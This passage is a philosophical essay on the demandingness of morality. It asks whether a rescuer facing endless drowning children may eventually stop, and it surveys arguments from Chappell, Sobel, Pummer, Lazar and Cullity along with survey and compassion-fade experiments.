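The political philosopher David Estlund makes a similar argument against people who appeal to human nature to limit what justice requires. In a 2011 article, Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Estlund accepts that we have no duty to do what we are unable to do. But Bill would succeed in disposing of his rubbish properly if he tried. He lacks only the will to try, and that doesn't cancel his duty. Estlund then imagines a queue behind Bill, in which everyone makes the same plea. If the plea doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse the next person either, even if the queue contains the whole human race.

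If being unable to bring yourself to do something doesn't cancel your duty to do it, that is a problem for the view that Lisa may stop because no human being could bring themselves to go on. It might seem an even bigger problem for the view that she may stop because going on is hard, since difficulty is a lesser obstacle than inability.

Chappell can answer that it depends on where the struggle comes from. Someone who cares little about others needs a lot of effort to act decently, so the ceiling on the effort required of them is high. If they come to care more and need only a quarter of the effort, the ceiling drops to a quarter of what it was, although they may have to do the same things as before. Bill's selfishness therefore gains him nothing, while Mara's fear may still count in her favour because it doesn't show that she cares too little.

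Slater doubts that effort-based views can exclude bad motives so easily, and tests a version that weighs the extra good an act would do against the extra effort it would take. In the test case, a runaway trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. A bystander could stop it with a heavy sandbag, or by shooting an innocent man, Bob, so that his body blocks the track. She would lose her legs on the way to either the sandbag or the gun, so she may do nothing. But she hates Bob, so going for the gun would take her far less effort. If the difference is big enough, this version permits her to shoot him.

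Compassion fatigue is harder to classify than fear or hatred. It makes the next rescue more difficult by blunting Lisa's concern for the child, and on Chappell's account, less concern raises the ceiling on the effort she can owe. Taken literally, this would mean that she owes more effort the more numb she becomes. A defender could reply that numbness after thirty years of rescues shows how much she has cared, and that adequate concern should be judged over a longer period than one evening. That seems reasonable, but it again depends on taking her past into account.

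Estlund's queue raises a further problem about the standard of adequate concern. If we set that standard by what decent people usually manage, then what morality requires depends on ordinary human weakness, and the queue was meant to show that a weakness doesn't change what morality requires just because it is common. Chappell might accept part of this. Chappell thinks there is also a sense of "ought" in which we ought always to do what is best, and ties permissibility to whether someone would deserve blame. So Chappell could agree with extremists that Lisa has most reason to save the next child. The disagreement with someone like Arneson, who would call her stopping wrong but blameless, is then largely about what we should mean by "wrong".

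### Why motivation should matter at all

Kagan asks, more basically, why a fact about what moves people should limit morality at all. People naturally bear grudges, but it doesn't follow that they may take revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the corresponding view of aid, that our failure to do more is a fault in us and not in the moral theory that requires more of us.

In *Oughts and Cans*, Lichtenberg (2010) challenges the idea that if we can't live up to morality's demands, that is our problem and not morality's. She argues, for both theoretical and practical reasons, that the language of duty and requirement may be poorly suited to describing what well-off people should do about dire poverty. If the same is true at the ponds, it may be a mistake to look for the exact rescue at which Lisa's duty ends, even though the children's deaths would be just as bad.

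The philosopher Brad Hooker has a more direct answer to Kagan. On Hooker's view, an act is right or wrong according to the code of rules that would do the most good if about 90 per cent of people accepted it. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, explains how human nature affects which code that is. People have to learn moral rules before they can live by them, so their motivation matters. Ordinary people are partial to themselves and their friends, and the difficulty of getting them to accept a code counts against it. Turning most of them into saints might take so much effort that a less demanding code would do more good overall.

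Sauchelli doubts that people are as hard to teach as this answer assumes. Novice Buddhists learn that there is no enduring self, which may encourage a more impartial ethics. People have also learned to accept human sacrifice and suicide attacks, and teaching them may not have taken much effort beyond starting early. These examples show that people can learn surprising beliefs and commit extreme acts, but not that most people could keep up daily rescues for 80 years. Still, they suggest that part of what we call a human limit may be a product of upbringing. If so, a society could narrow the permission to stop by raising its children differently.

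### Whose losses count

Sobel's objection threatens all these accounts. Joe would lose less by giving Sally a kidney than she would lose by dying without it. If a morality were too demanding because of the size of the losses people bear under it, Sally would have the stronger complaint, against a morality that lets Joe keep both kidneys. Yet no one makes this complaint on her behalf. Sobel infers that people who call the demand on Joe excessive already think that losses morality requires count for more than losses it allows. Consequentialists deny this, so the complaint that their view demands too much can't be the basic reason for rejecting it.

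The objection applies to the ponds. The hundredth child loses a whole life so that Lisa can rest. If we count her exhaustion as a demand but not the child's death, we have taken the step Sobel describes. Sobel adds that it seems morally suspect to care more about morality taking over our lives than about disease and famine doing so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty is demanding for the person it applies to, so only its effects on that person are relevant. This explains how people use the word "demanding", but Sobel also asks why morality should give priority to those effects.

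Chappell's appeal to difficulty is somewhat more successful. A morality that lets Joe refuse may be terrible for Sally, but it doesn't require her to do anything difficult. Only Joe faces a demand on his will, so if demandingness is about difficulty, only he can complain that morality is too demanding. But this doesn't yet show that sparing him a struggle matters enough to justify letting her die.

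Woollard (2016), in *V—Dimensions of Demandingness*, answers Sobel and Kagan by separating several dimensions of the objection. Sobel singles out Woollard's suggestion that it should generally be reasonable to expect people to choose to do what morality asks. On this view, an exhausted Lisa may have no duty to wade in again if it is unreasonable to expect her to. One of Sobel's two replies is that this relies on a rather self-centred view of what people have reason to do, because if we have strong reasons to promote the good of others, it may be quite reasonable to expect Lisa to continue.

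Sobel's other reply uses a case of theft, in which someone will die unless they take another person's kidney without consent. Morality forbids taking it, and nobody thinks the prospect of death makes it permissible. The patient might also find it almost unbearable to leave the kidney alone, but that wouldn't make taking it permissible either. So defenders of the second position need a further premise, that duties to help give way to sacrifice or difficulty more readily than duties not to harm. Many moderates already believe this, so Sobel's point doesn't refute their view. But it does mean that exhaustion alone can't justify Lisa's permission to stop.

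### When rescue becomes easy

If the permission to stop rests on how difficult rescuing is, people who find it easy have less of a claim to stop. Tom would have less of a claim to a day off than Mara, although he has saved as many children. If a therapist cured Mara's fear, she would lose her extra claim.

Chappell accepts this even in an extreme case. Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, and he can save either his best friend or five strangers. Choosing the strangers would be easy for him now, but when the pill wears off he will be devastated for the rest of his life. Chappell is inclined to say that Adam must save the five, if that is the best act. Chappell also says that people who would find it just as easy to direct every effort towards moral goals as not to ought to do so, because other people's lives matter more than our hobbies.

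Readers who think this exploits the selfless can adopt a hybrid view, on which effort and lost welfare both count. Chappell mentions this view but doesn't favour it. Adam's future grief could then excuse him. If Lisa were tireless, she could no longer point to how hard it is to go back to the ponds, but she could still point to the plays she would never see.

Defenders of the second position can apply one principle to every agent, that no one has to do more good than they can achieve with a certain amount of effort, and let the effort vary. The limits of duty then depend on psychology, which may seem odd, but the principle itself doesn't change. York, in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2024), points out that we wouldn't want to say that utilitarianism was true in the nineteenth century, when people could perhaps do little for distant strangers, and became false once they could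 do more. York also notes that moral demands vary with circumstances, since someone alone on the moon faces few or none.

Hooker's theory has a similar implication. Sauchelli notes that a saintly code might be the best one if human agents were different. On the difficulty view, the permission to stop weakens gradually as continuing gets easier. If fatigue and numbness make it hard for Lisa to continue after 500 rescues, a rescuer who tired half as quickly might have to go on for longer. A rescuer who never tired or grew numb, and found the thousandth rescue as easy to begin as the first, would be permitted to stop only to the extent that its other losses justified stopping. If difficulty is the only thing that counts, it would have no permission to stop.

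## The view that a tireless rescuer could also stop

Suppose Lisa never gets tired. The thousandth child moves her as much as the first did, and going back into the water takes very little willpower. Every rescue still takes $200 and five minutes, and if she performs all the rescues she can, she will have no house, no books and no free evenings. Some philosophers think she is still entitled to stop, because of the total she gives up or because she has a life of her own. On this view, tiredness is only one of many things that can make a rescue burdensome.

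### Small costs that add up

In 2022 the philosopher J. A. Thomson defended aggregationism, the view that when someone has many opportunities to help, each demanding little, the large total sacrifice of taking them all bears on what that person may do. Thomson agrees with extremists that the walker must save the child in the single pond, and is willing to assume that well-off people stand to the distant poor much as the walker stands to that child. But Thomson denies that it is therefore always wrong to decline a rescue that demands little. The judgement about the pond concerns someone who faces one rescue, so it doesn't settle what someone who faces thousands may do.

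Thomson draws parallels from ordinary life. Fans ask some celebrities for so many pictures that agreeing to them all would leave no time for anything else. Each photograph takes a moment and a refusal disappoints someone, yet celebrities may clearly refuse some requests. Thomson also imagines a man, Augustus, whom people keep offering rich food. He has some moral reason to accept each offer, since people don't like to see their hospitality turned down. No single helping will give him diabetes, but accepting them all might. The example requires that one helping do him no real harm, because if each gave him a severe stomach ache, he could refuse it for that reason alone and the total would be irrelevant.

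Nobody is suffering in the stories about Augustus and the celebrity, so compassion fatigue can't explain why we let them refuse. It might still affect our judgement about Lisa, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause if people grant the same kind of permission when nobody is suffering.

Ordinary tiredness is harder to rule out, because posing for photographs all day sounds exhausting. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (Cullity 2009) contains a better example for this purpose. Respect for other people's freedom sometimes requires us to accept small restrictions on our own, such as not driving at top speed through busy streets. But many of our ordinary freedoms greatly restrict somebody. Exhaust fumes limit where hypersensitive people can go, crowds keep people who hate them indoors, and a job applicant with many other options may take the post from someone with very few. Giving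 up any one of these freedoms would be a minor loss, but giving up all of them would leave us with far less liberty than most of us would find tolerable. Staying off the roads takes no stamina, so our objection to the total seems to have little to do with fatigue, although self-interest may well contribute to it.

The obvious weakness of these parallels is that a fan refused a photograph loses far less than a child who drowns. Celebrities may be free to refuse because each fan loses so little that even a modest total burden on the celebrity outweighs it. The examples make it plausible that total burdens can matter, but they don't show whether any total is large enough to excuse leaving a child to drown. Thomson accepts something like this. Thomson aims to show that moderates can consistently require the single rescue and allow Lisa to stop, and says explicitly that this doesn't establish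 that moderates are right.

### What Lisa can say to the next child

Extremists ask what Lisa's earlier rescues have to do with the child now in the water. Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, quotes Cullity on why this question is so hard to answer. A kind person saves a drowning man because he needs help, so help given to other people seems irrelevant to whether the rescuer cares enough about him. Lisa would then owe "the thousand-and-first person" exactly what she owed the first.

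Sin describes the moderate's idea as a kind of credit. Lisa's earlier rescues would entitle her to let a child drown later, although that child gained nothing from them. This seems to ignore what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a loss to another.

Thomson thinks the question is misleading because it treats Lisa's situation as a sequence in which one particular child comes next and has to be told why she won't help. If "the next child" means whoever would live if she saved one more, the question is why she should stop at this number and not a higher one. A complete moderate theory needs an answer, but this is a question about where the limit lies. It no longer implies that Lisa is setting one child's claim aside because of what she did for others.

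The difference is clearer if the ponds lie in a ring around Lisa and she decides each morning how many children to save that day. The children are then in no particular order, so none of them is the hundredth. In choosing a number, she decides how much of her life to give to all of them together, without telling any child that another child's rescue has cancelled their claim.

Cullity's own view of what Lisa may do resembles such a plan. In what Cullity calls "the nightmare scenario", a person meets practically unlimited numbers of people, wherever they go, whose lives they could save with little sacrifice. Cullity finds it more attractive to say that this person may spend the mornings saving lives and the afternoons having a life than that they must do nothing but rescue. A tireless person could claim the free afternoons too, because their purpose isn't to let the rescuer recover strength.

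Picturing the ponds in a ring makes Lisa's decision look less callous, but it doesn't determine how many children she must save before she may stop. Adding one more child to the morning's plan would still save a life for $200. Other limits don't help her either. The fair-share limit, which *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* disputes, is no use to her because she is alone at the ponds, and she can't argue that endless aid harms the children when they would otherwise drown.

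### A permission that grows

A fixed ratio of benefit to cost can't determine how many rescues are enough either, because if each rescue has a ratio of ten to one, a thousand of them together have the same ratio. Cullity points out that extremists can therefore let people give their own interests much more weight than other people's. As long as the walker must still save the child in the single-pond case with that extra weight, repeating the requirement will add up to an extreme demand.

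A cap on the total sacrifice required of a person over a lifetime would limit the duty to rescue, but in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who had reached the cap would not have to spend even $1 to save a drowning child.

The philosopher Theron Pummer proposes a rule that avoids both problems. It starts from the idea that, in a single choice, large losses should count for disproportionately more than small ones. Perhaps someone must put up with a headache if the benefit to others is at least five times their own loss, but may refuse to give up their legs or their life unless the benefit is twenty or thirty times the loss. Pummer extends this idea to a person's whole life. The more someone has sacrificed or will sacrifice over time, the more good a further sacrifice must do, relative to its size, before they have to make it.

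This formula is an invented example of such a rule and does not come from Pummer. Each rescue does 10 units of good and requires a sacrifice of *c* units from the rescuer, whose total sacrifice from the rescues so far is *C*. The rescuer must perform the next rescue only if its ratio of benefit to sacrifice, 10/*c*, is greater than 5 + *C*/10.

With *c* = 1, every rescue has a ratio of 10. At the start *C* is zero and a rescue must have a ratio above 5 to be a duty, so the first rescue qualifies. After 50 rescues, *C* is 50 and the required ratio has risen to 10. The next rescue does not exceed it, so the duty ends. In general, the duty lasts while *C* is less than 100/*c* − 50, and dividing that figure by *c* gives the number of rescues.

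| Cost of each rescue | Benefit divided by cost | Rescues before the duty ends | Total cost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 300 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9,500 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 995,000 | 9,950 |
| 0 | no finite value | the duty never ends | 0 |

Fatigue affects this calculation only by raising *c*. A rescuer who never tires reaches the end of the duty later than one who tires easily, but still reaches it as long as each rescue requires some sacrifice. At one rescue a day, 995,000 rescues would take more than 2,700 years. A rescuer who worked around the clock and needed five minutes for each could finish and stop after about nine and a half years.

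A less welcome result is that people who lose less per rescue have to give up more in total. When the loss from each rescue falls from 1 to 0.5, the rescuer has to save six times as many children and bear three times the total loss. The exact figures depend on the formula, but whenever the required ratio rises with past sacrifice, smaller sacrifices take longer to make rescue optional, and the rescuer will have lost more by that point. Some readers may find this unfair to efficient rescuers. Defenders can reply that each unit an efficient rescuer gives up saves many more children.

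The rule does better than a cap when some rescues demand more than others. Suppose a rescuer has lost 50 units and may now decline rescues in which they would lose 1 more. If they can save a child by losing only 0.01, the ratio is 1,000. The rule now requires a rescue when the ratio is above 10, so they must still save the child.

Rescues that require very little sacrifice raise a harder problem if they never stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that however much people have sacrificed, they should still have to save a life if doing so only dirties their clothes. On the formula above, that stops being true when the total sacrifice reaches 9,950 units, if dirtying clothes counts as 0.01. We could prevent this by making the required ratio level off at, say, 500, but then rescues at 0.01 would always be compulsory and the total would grow without end, which moderates wanted to avoid. So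 moderates can't both limit the total and require every rescue that involves minimal sacrifice. Human beings hardly notice this conflict because, at one such rescue a day, they die long before it arises.

Pummer also separates reasons that permit an act from reasons that require it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Pummer's book, *The Rules of Rescue*, applies this distinction to a case where someone may save no one but, if they help at all, must save the larger of two groups. They have a strong enough permitting reason to do nothing, such as the great loss they would suffer by helping, but no comparable reason to save the smaller group instead.

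This helps with Slater's collapsing building, where a rescuer can save one child by losing both arms, or two children by losing both arms and catching a cold. Suppose the formula counts losing both arms as a loss of 60 units and the cold as a loss of 0.1. Saving one child does 10 units of good for a loss of 60, so no one has to do it. But for someone willing to lose their arms, saving the second child does another 10 units of good for a loss of only 0.1. That is a ratio of 100, and in this case any ratio above 11 makes the rescue required. The rescuer may stay out of the building, but if they go in, they must save both children. That result was hard to get from Chappell's limit on effort.

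Pummer's permission applies only to agents that can lose something. Losing money, friendships or the chance to read books would count, even if the agent never tired. An agent that lost nothing by a rescue would never build up a total loss, so it would have to continue indefinitely. We therefore can't tell how long a rescuer must go on just from knowing that it is tireless. We would also have to know what else it cared about and how much of that each rescue took away.

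### Whose time it is

Someone who thinks Lisa is never permitted to stop can accept the arithmetic and still ask why the required ratio should rise. The formula reproduces the judgement that she may eventually stop, which is what is in dispute. Moderates therefore look for a reason why she may stop, and several have found one that doesn't depend on effort.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Woollard argues that our bodies, time and resources truly belong to us only if we have some permission to favour ourselves. If Lisa had to give up her evening whenever a stranger would benefit slightly more from it, the evening would be no more hers than the stranger's, however much stamina she had.

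However, the children at the ponds would benefit far more than slightly, and a person can own something and still have to use it for others in an emergency. A man who owns the only rope on the beach must throw it to a drowning swimmer, and it remains his rope. But if swimmers needed it every five minutes for the rest of his life, he would have almost no say over its use. Similarly, Lisa keeps almost all her authority over her time if she must make one rescue, but hardly any if the rescues never end. Woollard's argument therefore gives a reason to treat the series differently from the single pond, which a fixed multiplier does not.

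Woollard's argument applies only to an agent whose body, time or possessions are its own to control. A lifeguard on duty has signed away some of that control until the end of the shift. If a tireless rescuer existed purely to serve someone else and had no rightful say over its own hours, the argument would not apply to it, unless we thought it ought to have such a say.

Seana Shiffrin emphasises freedom of choice. Suppose two careers would be equally good for you, but one would help others a little more. Many people think you may still choose the less helpful one. A loss of welfare can't explain this, because you would be just as well off either way. The explanation may be that you are free to decide the main course of your life, and you wouldn't be if you always had to take the more helpful option.

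To have this freedom, an agent must be able to compare different ways of living and carry out the one it chooses. A tireless rescuer could have that ability but would be unable to use it if the ponds took up all its time, even though the work never felt like a burden. But the career example involves only a slightly greater benefit to others, and justifying leaving a child in the water would take a much stronger claim. Shiffrin's reason is most convincing when there are so many rescues that the rescuer has no choices about how to live.

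Kagan objects generally that arguments of this kind restate, in more impressive language, the belief that we may sometimes do less than the best. Calling the rescuer's evening "hers", for instance, may just mean that she needn't give it up. A good answer would derive the permission from something we have other reasons to believe.

### Mattering as more than a place for value

Lazar, in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options*, attempts such an answer, partly out of dissatisfaction with arguments from human weakness. Those arguments start from the fact that people can't be as strongly motivated by a stranger's good as by their own. This may explain why we needn't die for strangers. But most of us could manage to give up one evening a fortnight to help a local charity, and many people think that this is optional too. Lazar makes the same objection to arguments that appeal to our integrity or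 to the projects that give our lives meaning, since an occasional evening of volunteering threatens neither. (As Lazar admits, defenders of these arguments could reply that volunteering is less optional than people suppose.)

Lazar starts from the idea that moral status has two parts. The first, which Lazar takes from utilitarians, is that a person's well-being matters, so how an act affects them can make it right or wrong. The second is that the person matters unconditionally, not just to the extent that a decision affects their interests. Without the second part, each of us would be like "a cell in a spreadsheet", important only for what we add to the total.

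If Lisa had to accept a loss of *X* units of well-being whenever someone else would gain *X* + 1, her only role in deciding what she should do would be to supply one number in the sum. Lazar concludes that if she matters unconditionally, she can't have such a duty. The philosopher Frances Kamm similarly argues that if people always had to do whatever promoted the most good, they would matter merely as means to it, and that to be ends in themselves, they need some permission to do less.

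Lazar's argument is less vulnerable to Kagan's complaint because it has implications beyond the one it was designed for. It permits people to put themselves last as well as first. Someone crossing a desert may give the last of the water to a companion who needs it less, and someone choosing a takeaway may order the meal they will enjoy less. A duty to produce the most well-being would forbid both. At the ponds, Lazar's argument would allow Lisa to carry on after her duty had ended, even if she lost more from a rescue than the child gained.

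The children also have moral status, and Lazar thinks this requires other people to accept reasonable losses for their sake. The calculation with *X* and *X* + 1 rules out a duty to accept any loss that is smaller than someone else's gain. It doesn't settle whether Lisa may refuse to give $200 when the alternative is a child's death, or how the answer changes after hundreds of rescues. Lazar therefore needs an account of when the total becomes unreasonable, and Pummer's rising ratio could provide one. The two views fit together fairly well, because Lazar explains why there should be a permission to refuse and Pummer describes how it might grow.

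On this account, only an agent with moral status is permitted to stop. Lazar thinks moral status most probably rests on rational agency, though the paper doesn't defend this. If so, that would count against limiting the permission to creatures that tire, because a rescuer could reason as well as Lisa, or better, without ever needing sleep.

### What helping people presupposes

Cullity's main argument starts from the people we help. In Koltonski's illustration, someone on the way to an audition at the Juilliard School can't pay the subway fare, and you could easily pay it for them. If you ought to pay it, it can't be wrong for them to pursue a career in music. Cullity's example is a family that has long been apart. It would be wrong to refuse a small effort to reunite them, and that would make no sense if it were wrong for them to enjoy a family life.

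Koltonski reconstructs the following argument from Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*. Friendships, families and personal projects all involve partiality, because people who have them give them more than an impartial view would allow. Extremists must say that in a world full of desperate need, it is wrong to live a life with much room for such things. But no one can have a duty to help people get what it would be wrong for them to have. So if extremists are right, we have no duty to pay the fare or reunite the family. Cullity finds this absurd and concludes that lives with room for such things are permissible, for helpers as well as for those they help.

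A child Lisa saved might grow up and want to learn the violin. Lisa would gladly lend her the bus fare to the lesson. If an extremist is right, the young woman shouldn't go, because she could be rescuing children at the ponds.

Arneson replies that this confuses what is right with what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the reply with a gift of $1,000. If you spend the money on your own pleasures, the pleasure is still a good in your life, even if you acted wrongly. If you give it to much poorer people and they spend it on pleasures, they may act wrongly too, but their pleasure is a greater good because they started with so much less. Giving the money away therefore produces more good than keeping it. An extremist can approve of the gift without approving of everything the recipients do with it.

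Arneson's reply is persuasive when an act is wrong only because the agent could have done something better. A doctor should cure a patient's migraine even if the patient will spend the evening watching football when they could have been volunteering. Cullity's principle looks much stronger for other kinds of wrong, such as theft. A thief's enjoyment of a stolen car gives no one a duty to help start it. Extremists who think a violin lesson is wrong presumably mean that it is wrong only because there is something better to do. They can then consistently say that Lisa should lend the bus fare, though they must also think the young woman should turn round and join her.

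Koltonski challenges the argument differently, by separating two questions that moderates tend to conflate: whether people are morally entitled to live their own lives, and whether that entitlement limits their duty to help. Koltonski accepts the entitlement but argues that it needn't limit the duty. In a world with widespread desperate need, the duty of aid can be so demanding that it takes over a well-off person's life, although this ought not to happen. Social, political and economic institutions are partly responsible for the need, and to that extent they wrong the well-off person too. Koltonski calls this predicament domination by duty.

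Lisa could be entitled to an evening at the theatre and still have to spend it in the water. The hackers have wronged her by making each rescue cost $200, but the ponds just formed, and no institution seems to be to blame for them. Even if her entitlement never lets her leave, it could give her a claim to compensation and give other people a duty to drain the ponds. A tireless rescuer with a life of its own could make the same complaints.

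Koltonski's distinction challenges Woollard's argument as well as Cullity's. Moderates need to show not only that Lisa has an entitlement to her life, but that it reduces what the children can claim from her. Thomson's parallels offer some support, since we don't say that the celebrity must pose for every fan and is merely unlucky to have so many. That support is limited, though, because no fan will die without a photograph.

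Even if Cullity's argument succeeds, it protects only rescuers who have, or could have, friendships or projects they care about more than an impartial view would recommend. Such attachments may be valuable even to someone who never tires. A permission to stop would protect nothing for an agent without attachments, since its life apart from rescuing would contain none of the goods Cullity has in mind.

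### Autonomy without welfare

These requirements usually go together, because humans who have plans can also be better or worse off. But Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that there could be individuals whose autonomy merits respect even though nothing is good or bad for them.

Suppose a tireless rescuer has worked out a plan to map every cave in a mountain range, but rescues at the ponds keep interrupting it. Giving up the plan wouldn't leave the rescuer any worse off. If only lost welfare counts as a sacrifice, it sacrifices nothing with each rescue, so on Pummer's rule its duty would never end. Lazar's argument doesn't clearly apply. The rescuer might have moral status because it can reason, but the case against a duty to trade *X* for *X* + 1 begins with a loss of well-being, and this rescuer has no well-being to lose.

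Woollard's and Shiffrin's views give the tireless rescuer a stronger case for stopping, since its time might be its own and it has chosen how to live. Costs can also include restrictions on freedom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes in discussing Shiffrin and Pummer. If they do, each interruption adds a small cost, and the total can grow until the rescuer is permitted to return to its caves. Many people will hesitate to accept this, because it weighs a child's life against a plan whose failure would hurt no one, not even the rescuer. Someone who thinks that only lost welfare can outweigh a child's claim should conclude that this rescuer is never permitted to stop, even before we settle whether any actual AI system has welfare or a plan of its own.

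## What causes the intuition: experiments on judgement, fatigue and compassion

All three positions on Lisa assume that most people think she may eventually stop. If hardly anyone did, there would be no intuition to discredit or defend. Timmerman and Alexander did not survey anyone, but the philosopher Attila Tanyi and the psychologist Martin Bruder have asked people about a related claim, that consequentialism becomes unreasonable when its demands on us are great enough.

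### Whether people reject high demands

In *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, Bruder and Tanyi (2014) asked 143 students and staff at a German university to choose between doing the most good and doing well for themselves. In one of their four stories, you have just qualified as a civil engineer and can go to an African country to build an orphanage. No one else has applied, and without you the children will have no shelter. Then a friend offers you a job at home. The offer ranges from simply a job, in the mildest version, to a very well paid position you have always dreamed of, in the most tempting. Each participant read four versions of one story and, after each, said what they would do, what was the thing to do "overall", and what morality demanded.

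As the job became more attractive, more people thought taking it was the thing to do. But averaged across the four stories, fewer than half rejected the sacrifice even in the most tempting versions. The highest figure was 63 per cent, in a story about giving away a large inheritance. Many of those who rejected the sacrifice still thought morality demanded it. Fewer than 28 per cent both rejected the sacrifice overall and denied that morality demanded it.

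Since people may be generous with imaginary sacrifices, the second experiment used real money. The researchers asked 357 people to divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, and promised to carry out the decision of one participant chosen at random. Some participants first wrote down three ways they could spend €100, while others thought about uses for a piece of paper. Some believed they had earned the money by estimating the number of dots in pictures, while others were given it without doing any work. Those who believed they had earned the money and had also thought about spending it considered it reasonable to keep a little under 60 per cent, and said they would actually keep 67.5 per cent. When the researchers asked about morality alone, participants thought on average that they should keep 26 per cent.

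Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, then surveyed 1,001 adults who matched the German population in age, gender and education. In one of the eight stories, you meet a freezing homeless person when you have no cash but are wearing a jacket, which cost either €30 or €180 and may or may not be an old favourite. The researchers dropped two stories because few people had rejected the demand in them. In the other six, a higher financial cost and a stronger personal attachment each made people more likely to reject the demand. These effects were modest, accounting for about 4 and 5 per cent of the variation in answers after allowing for other factors. Fewer than 55 per cent rejected even the highest demands, and fewer than 29 per cent also denied that morality made those demands. People with the least schooling rejected the demands slightly more often than the rest (about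 45 per cent compared with 40 per cent).

Bruder and Tanyi note that other studies of moral intuitions have often found about 90 per cent agreement. They conclude that their results cast doubt on whether people widely share the intuition that consequentialism asks too much. This seems fair for the stories they used. Philosophers who write that "we" find such demands absurd probably overestimate how many people agree with them.

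The results are harder to apply to Lisa, because participants had to say which of two options morality demanded. Anyone who thought the engineer was free to take either job could not answer accurately. If such people chose the orphanage because it was more admirable, the surveys undercounted those who believe in a limit. The participants were also all in Germany, so custom may account for some of the answers. Bruder and Tanyi expect a similar pattern elsewhere but accept that this needs testing.

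### Small demands that never end

Most of these stories involve one large sacrifice, whereas Lisa faces a long series of small ones. A follow-up study by Bruder and Tanyi comes closer to her situation. It presented 265 students and staff with six cases from the philosophical literature. The table shows the percentage who chose the less demanding option for each question.

| Case | What they would do | The thing to do overall | What morality demands |
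|---|---|---|---|
| Send all your money to disaster victims | 96 | 79 | 59 |
| Spend thirty years working with destitute people | 94 | 58 | 40 |
| Take an unfulfilling banking job and donate all your earnings | 72 | 64 | 56 |
| Go back into a burning building for a second child and suffer third-degree burns | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Give a pound to charity instead of buying chocolate, and perhaps every spare pound | 41 | 17 | 10 |
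| Volunteer instead of watching television, and perhaps whenever you are free | 90 | 62 | 34 |

The burning building is the only case in which you have already rescued someone. Only 22 per cent thought you should leave the second child, although going back meant serious burns. Most people seem to think that one earlier rescue does little to excuse you from another. We can't infer from this what they would think after several hundred rescues.

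The last two cases both concern small demands that keep recurring, yet 62 per cent sided with the television and only 17 per cent with the chocolate. Fatigue might explain this gap, since the television case begins at the end of "a long, tiring day", but so might any of several other differences. The television case also states that if you volunteer whenever you can, you will never have time for yourself again. The chocolate case mentions how many children your spare pounds could save but not how poor you would become, so participants may have been thinking about a single pound. The television case asks for time and the chocolate case for money, and only the chocolate case names a child's illness that the gift would prevent.

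In the answers about television, 90 per cent said they would stay on the sofa and 66 per cent said that morality demanded volunteering, so at least 56 per cent must have said both. If people treated whatever they could bring themselves to do as permissible, we wouldn't expect so many to admit that they would fall short of what morality demands. However, some may have said that morality demanded more because they felt they ought to.

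### One child or several

Lisa faces hundreds of children, and the number itself may make each child matter less to a reader. Psychologists use the term compassion fade for a fall in concern or giving as the number of people in need rises. Unlike compassion fatigue, it can appear within minutes, in someone who hasn't yet helped anyone.

*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) compared how much Swedish students would give to one hungry child and to two. In the first group, 208 students saw a photograph and description of a seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both, and said how much of 70 Swedish crowns they would hypothetically donate. They offered an average of 37.7 crowns to one child and 26.3 to the two together. A second group of 168 students, who had just earned 70 real crowns, gave an average of 24.5 to one child and 21.5 to the two together. The difference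 for real money is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will favour the single child.

A third study measured activity in the cheek muscles that people use to smile, as a sign of pleasant feeling. The 107 participants gave an average of 24.9 crowns when they saw one child, 23.4 when they saw two and 21.3 when they saw eight. Their smiling muscles became less active as the number of children rose, and this decline, unlike activity in the frowning muscles, statistically accounted for the fall in giving.

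These results bear on Alexander's suggestion that people excuse the 37th refusal because the rewards of rescuing have faded by then. If pleasure moves people to help, they may more readily excuse someone who no longer feels it. Participants in the muscle study also gave more, and felt better, early in the session than later. The results offer less support for Unger's idea that helping a few feels futile when many are in need. Participants in the first study thought their donation was less likely to make a real difference when there were two children, but that belief did not explain why they gave less. Two children are not many, though, so a feeling of futility might still matter at the ponds.

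In a further study of 131 students, participants offered an average of 31.8 crowns to one child and 20.0 to eight unrelated children shown in separate photographs. When the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family, the average was 32.1. Participants also thought the family needed more help, so the grouping may have changed their beliefs as well as their feelings. If compassion fade contributes to the intuition about Lisa, we would expect readers to be less willing to let her stop when all the drowning children belong to one family or school.

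The evidence that compassion fades at all is mixed. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) reports that published results range from medium-sized effects in favour of the single victim, through no effect, to small effects in the opposite direction. Slovic and Västfjäll, who helped run the Swedish studies, co-wrote this less favourable assessment. In the paper's own new sample of 1,177 Americans, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, the opposite of compassion fade.

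### Turning the feeling down

Hagman and colleagues collected those data to test an explanation of compassion fade. In 2011 the psychologists Cameron and Payne had proposed that people can feel strongly for a group but hold the feeling back when they expect helping to be costly. They showed 120 students either one child or eight children from Darfur and told some of them that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Among these students, those who saw one child reported more compassion than those who saw eight. Among the other students, those who saw eight children reported more.

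That would be an attractive explanation of Lisa's case. Anyone who lets the hundredth child's terror affect them fully will find it hard to say that Lisa may walk past. A reader who senses where the argument is leading might therefore stop feeling for the children before judging what she owes them.

The new study used the same materials with nearly ten times as many people and did not find the pattern. Expecting a donation question did not change the difference between participants' compassion for one child and their compassion for eight. The amounts they offered and the changes in their mood did not show the predicted pattern either. Seeing eight children put people in a worse mood than seeing one, which we would not expect if they were successfully protecting themselves from distress.

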